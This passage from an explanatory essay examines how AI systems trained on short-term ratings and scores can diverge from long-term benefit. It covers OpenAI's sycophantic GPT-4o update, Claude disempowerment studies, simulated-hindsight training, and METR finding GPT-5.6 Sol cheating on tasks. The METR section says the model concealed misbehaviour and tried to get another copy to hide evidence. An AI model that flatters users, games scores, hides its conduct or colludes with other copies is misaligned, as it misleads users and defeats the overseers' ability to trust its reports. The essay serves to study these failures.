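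Athey and colleagues tested whether early results could predict long-term effects, using a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients that began in Riverside, California, in the late 1980s. Researchers had tracked 4,405 people offered its services and 1,040 people not eligible for them. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The team set the long-term results aside and built an index from employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters, using records from three other places in California to learn how these predicted later employment. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. If they had assumed that the average effect over the first six quarters would last, they would have estimated 11.7 points, which is too high because the programme's early effects faded.

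The team could test the assumptions because they had nine years of data. With six quarters of outcomes, they found no clear sign that the programme affected later employment except through those outcomes. But the early outcomes did not predict later employment in quite the same way in Riverside as elsewhere, which broke one of the assumptions, although the estimate was still close. Without assuming surrogacy, the first six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Someone who uses the index because the long-term results aren't in yet can't test the assumptions this way.

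Surrogacy is most likely to fail when someone deliberately tries to improve the short-term outcomes. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. Clickbait gets more clicks without making anyone want the product, so an index based on clicks would wrongly predict more sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error. Schools can create a similar problem by teaching to the test, and using several tests can help.

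Suppose records from other countries show that industrial output is 1% higher 20 years later for every ten-minute reduction in annual power cuts, because countries with fewer cuts have usually looked after their equipment. The automated manager's trial reduced power cuts by 30 minutes a year, so the index predicts a 3% gain. But the manager might have done this by postponing maintenance shutdowns, in which case the early figures would look excellent while the equipment wore out.

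The minister's staff could add equipment inspections to the index. But training the manager to raise the new index would still reward any other way of improving the measurements without improving the grid. The staff would have to anticipate these, including any that became possible only with an automated manager and so never appeared in the old records.

Choosing the plan with the highest score leads to overestimates even if nobody is gaming the index. Suppose an AI system compares 1,000 plans, none of which would affect output, and the index's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest-scoring plan will typically appear to raise output by about three points. The index is right on average across all the plans, but it badly overrates the one the minister would choose.

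### Predicting a number and judging a life

Some facts about the distant future will be easy enough to check when the time comes. *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes a Metaculus tournament in which members of the public and 20 professional forecasters predicted measures of technology, development and social progress up to a century ahead. If a model trained on short-term forecasts could also reliably predict life expectancy, electricity prices and power cuts for the next 30 years, these long-run facts would be accessible by transfer. If the model could also predict how each of the minister's options would change them, she could reject plans likely to lead to blackouts or early deaths without settling what flourishing means.

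She would still have to judge whether life in the predicted future was good. Suppose the model forecasts a life expectancy of 86 years and 20 minutes of power cuts a year if she hands over the grid, and 84 years and 60 minutes if she doesn't. It also forecasts that a foreign supplier could shut down the grid in the first case but not in the second. Even if all these forecasts were correct, she couldn't work out from them how much two years of life are worth compared with that loss of independence. Predicted satisfaction ratings wouldn't settle it either, because people can be persuaded to be satisfied with little.

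Christiano suggested that "total reward over the next 50 years" might become accessible by generalizing from total reward over the next 50 minutes. Similarly, trainers can check how a system's actions affect a company's recorded bank balance after an hour, a day or a month, so a model could learn from the same measure over longer and longer periods. They can't check how well placed people are to flourish in this way, because even after an hour that depends on what happens later.

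A harmful long-term goal might therefore become accessible before a good one. The evidence so far doesn't show that models can predict any such quantity decades ahead, and early results could also mislead a system that tried to increase its own long-run reward. However, Christiano noted that even inexact transfer might be dangerous. A model that failed to extend "total reward" correctly might still predict some other long-term quantity that fitted its internal representation. Pursuing that quantity could give the model a reason to seek influence, even if nobody had chosen the quantity as a goal. If a model meant to predict flourishing made the same kind of error, people would get a forecast of something else.

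## Observed behaviour of systems trained on approval and scores

People can rate a chatbot's answer seconds after reading it, but they may not find out for months whether following it helped them. Developers train on the quick ratings because those arrive in time. If Christiano is right, this training should sometimes favour answers that people like over answers that help them. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, so researchers can look for this effect outside the laboratory.

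### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This time it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in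 check.

Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the frank answer. If the developer adds the two signals, training favours the flattering answer, which scores 1.4 to the frank answer's 1.3.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. Like Christiano's imaginary company run entirely by A/B tests, OpenAI trusted its measurements over the testers' judgment, which nobody could quantify. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

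OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter of OpenAI's two accounts, attributes the mistake to focusing "too much on short-term feedback" and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should catch advice that people later regret, but it would miss any harm they never notice.

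Both accounts come from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the thumbs-up signal had contributed. The sycophancy also wasn't inaccessible in Christiano's sense, because testers partly noticed it before the release and ordinary use exposed it in two days. OpenAI could add a test for it afterwards, and could have checked for it before the release but hadn't.

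### Highly rated conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for less obvious harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

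It is seldom possible to tell someone's values from a transcript, so the team mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a man's unfounded belief that his relatives are spying on him, judge whether his partner is a bad person, or write every message he sends her.

A small model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of disempowerment. On a sample that people also labelled, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe would still meet it.

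Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Signs that people had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because many people never return to a conversation to report what happened.

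To find out how people felt about these conversations, the team used a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was still above average where people had evidently adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had evidently acted or judged against their own values, since many of the people in this second group expressed regret.

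The last result fits Christiano's argument best. Someone who believes a false answer can't mark it down for being false, so a developer who trained on these ratings would reward the model for convincing users of false answers. However, users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

The team also tested an alternative to raw ratings, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The share of disempowering selections changed little when there were more replies to choose from. This reward model therefore didn't make the problem much worse, as raw ratings might have, but it didn't correct it either.

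Sharma and colleagues faced a version of Christiano's problem themselves. They wanted to know whether people were living by their own values, but they could only check whether a model from the same family as the chatbot rated a transcript as risky.

### Wellbeing over days and weeks

A controlled trial can establish whether chatbots make people better off, which ratings can't. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured people's loneliness before and after daily chatbot sessions for a week. People felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were then less lonely than the control group. Their loneliness also declined over the week by about 0.9 points a day on the study's scale, but it declined by about 1.4 points a day in the control group. The researchers therefore attributed the gradual decline to taking part in a week-long study, and there was no clear sign that the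 daily relief from the chatbot accumulated.

Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 randomised trials of sustained use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues also state in their title that people "readily follow personal advice from AI". This is evidence of a gap between how willingly people take advice and how much it helps them, though a lack of benefit isn't the same as harm.

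Trials can also measure outcomes that a thumbs-up button misses. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a longer randomised trial, scored people's emotional dependence on a chatbot from 1 to 5, based partly on how distressed they felt when separated from it. Someone could become more dependent and still rate the chatbot highly. Questionnaires like this make more of a person's wellbeing accessible, but only while the trial lasts.

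### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

If people rate advice too early, developers could have them rate it later. Waiting is slow, and exposing people to bad advice to see what happens is unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating the consequences instead. Their method has four steps:

1. The chatbot advises a customer.
2. The customer decides what to do.
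3. A second model, the simulator, describes how the decision turns out.
4. An evaluator, who now knows the outcome, rates the advice.

An evaluator who rates advice immediately has to predict its outcome, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer does, not on what the chatbot said, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating.

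The main experiment was set in an imaginary shop. The chatbot had the full specifications of three products, and the customer had to ask it about a requirement. For example, a customer might need an 8K television and want the cheapest one. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one scored about 0.77.

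Researchers trained small Llama models as chatbots and used a larger one as the customer, simulator and evaluator. In one test, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases averaged a score of −0.71. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight averaged a rating of 0.41, but its customers' purchases averaged 0.18.

The team then recruited 200 people to shop for about five minutes with help from a trained chatbot. They rated the chatbot once after deciding what to buy, and again after any who bought a product had learned whether it met their requirement.

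| Chatbot's training | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating (out of 5) | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Training on hindsight ratings in the shop also made a chatbot more accurate on several unrelated tests. On one set of tests for invented facts, its average accuracy was 50%, compared with 44% before training and 43% after training on immediate ratings. Honesty about products evidently transferred to some other questions, although people could check those too.

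Simulated hindsight avoids a long wait but requires trust in the simulator. In the shop example, this trust was easy to justify because the simulator only had to determine whether the product met the requirement. For the energy minister's decision, it would have to predict whether the country could take back its grid in a crisis, and include that prediction in its description. If it described only what officials would see on their screens, her staff might approve a future in which the screens showed false information.

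Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator are fairly harmless because the chatbot can't influence them. When they used the small chatbot model as its own simulator, the purchases still scored 0.12. But training can still exploit such errors. If the simulator always predicted that automated grids run smoothly, training would reward advice to automate them.

In one failure the researchers reported, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight told him that only the $950 model met his requirement, and he bought it. Hindsight covered only the product he chose, so an evaluator would have learned that the racks were adjustable but not that he could have saved $180. The researchers also tried giving evaluators full information about every product. Ratings then matched good purchases more closely, but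 this method works only if someone has that information.

They also proved a bound on how much a limited period of hindsight can miss. If each step's value lies between r₁ and r₂, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, then N steps of hindsight misjudge the difference between two courses of action by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r₂ − r₁) / (1 − γ).

Hindsight from a simulator works less well the more people care about the long run. If the simulator looks N steps ahead and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, at most γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest difference possible over all time lies beyond the simulation. Suppose each step is a year and the simulator covers 30 years perfectly. If γ is 0.9, that share is at most 4%. If γ is 0.99, because people care nearly as much about later generations as about themselves, it can be up to 73%.

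### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

A model scored by a program rather than a person may be able to get a good score without doing the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

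METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task doesn't allow. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
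|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves out those four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of its own three estimates robust.

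The results are evidence that the model's behaviour depends on how a task is scored, and METR also observed the model reasoning about the test environment. The results don't establish that training on scores caused the cheating. METR noted that prompts and task wording can also affect how often the model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

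METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. An evaluation simulator would likewise show no problems wherever its evaluators could check.

### Whether the models knew better

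Christiano's argument also requires that the model have the better answer internally. OpenAI's accounts don't establish this for GPT-4o, which may have had no estimate of what would be good for its users in the long run. A model can learn that praise gets high ratings without learning how praise affects people.

When Claude agreed with a man that his relatives were spying on him, it may have judged the claim unlikely, or it may simply have continued his story without assessing it. Researchers could test this by presenting the same claim in a neutral setting and asking Claude how plausible it is. If Claude called it implausible, that would be some evidence that it had also judged the claim implausible in the original conversation.

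Liang and colleagues' shop example comes closer, because the chatbot misstated specifications that were correct in its instructions. But the team didn't test whether the model kept track of the correct specification while giving the wrong one, and anyone with the product list could have caught the error.

METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. This is the strongest sign in these cases of a system withholding something it had information about. However, the model was hiding its own recent conduct, which OpenAI's monitoring could uncover, whereas nobody has comparable records of whether a piece of advice will leave people doing well in thirty years.

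People found all of these gaps because they had a second source of evidence, such as a tester's unease, a user's regret, a list of specifications or a monitoring log.
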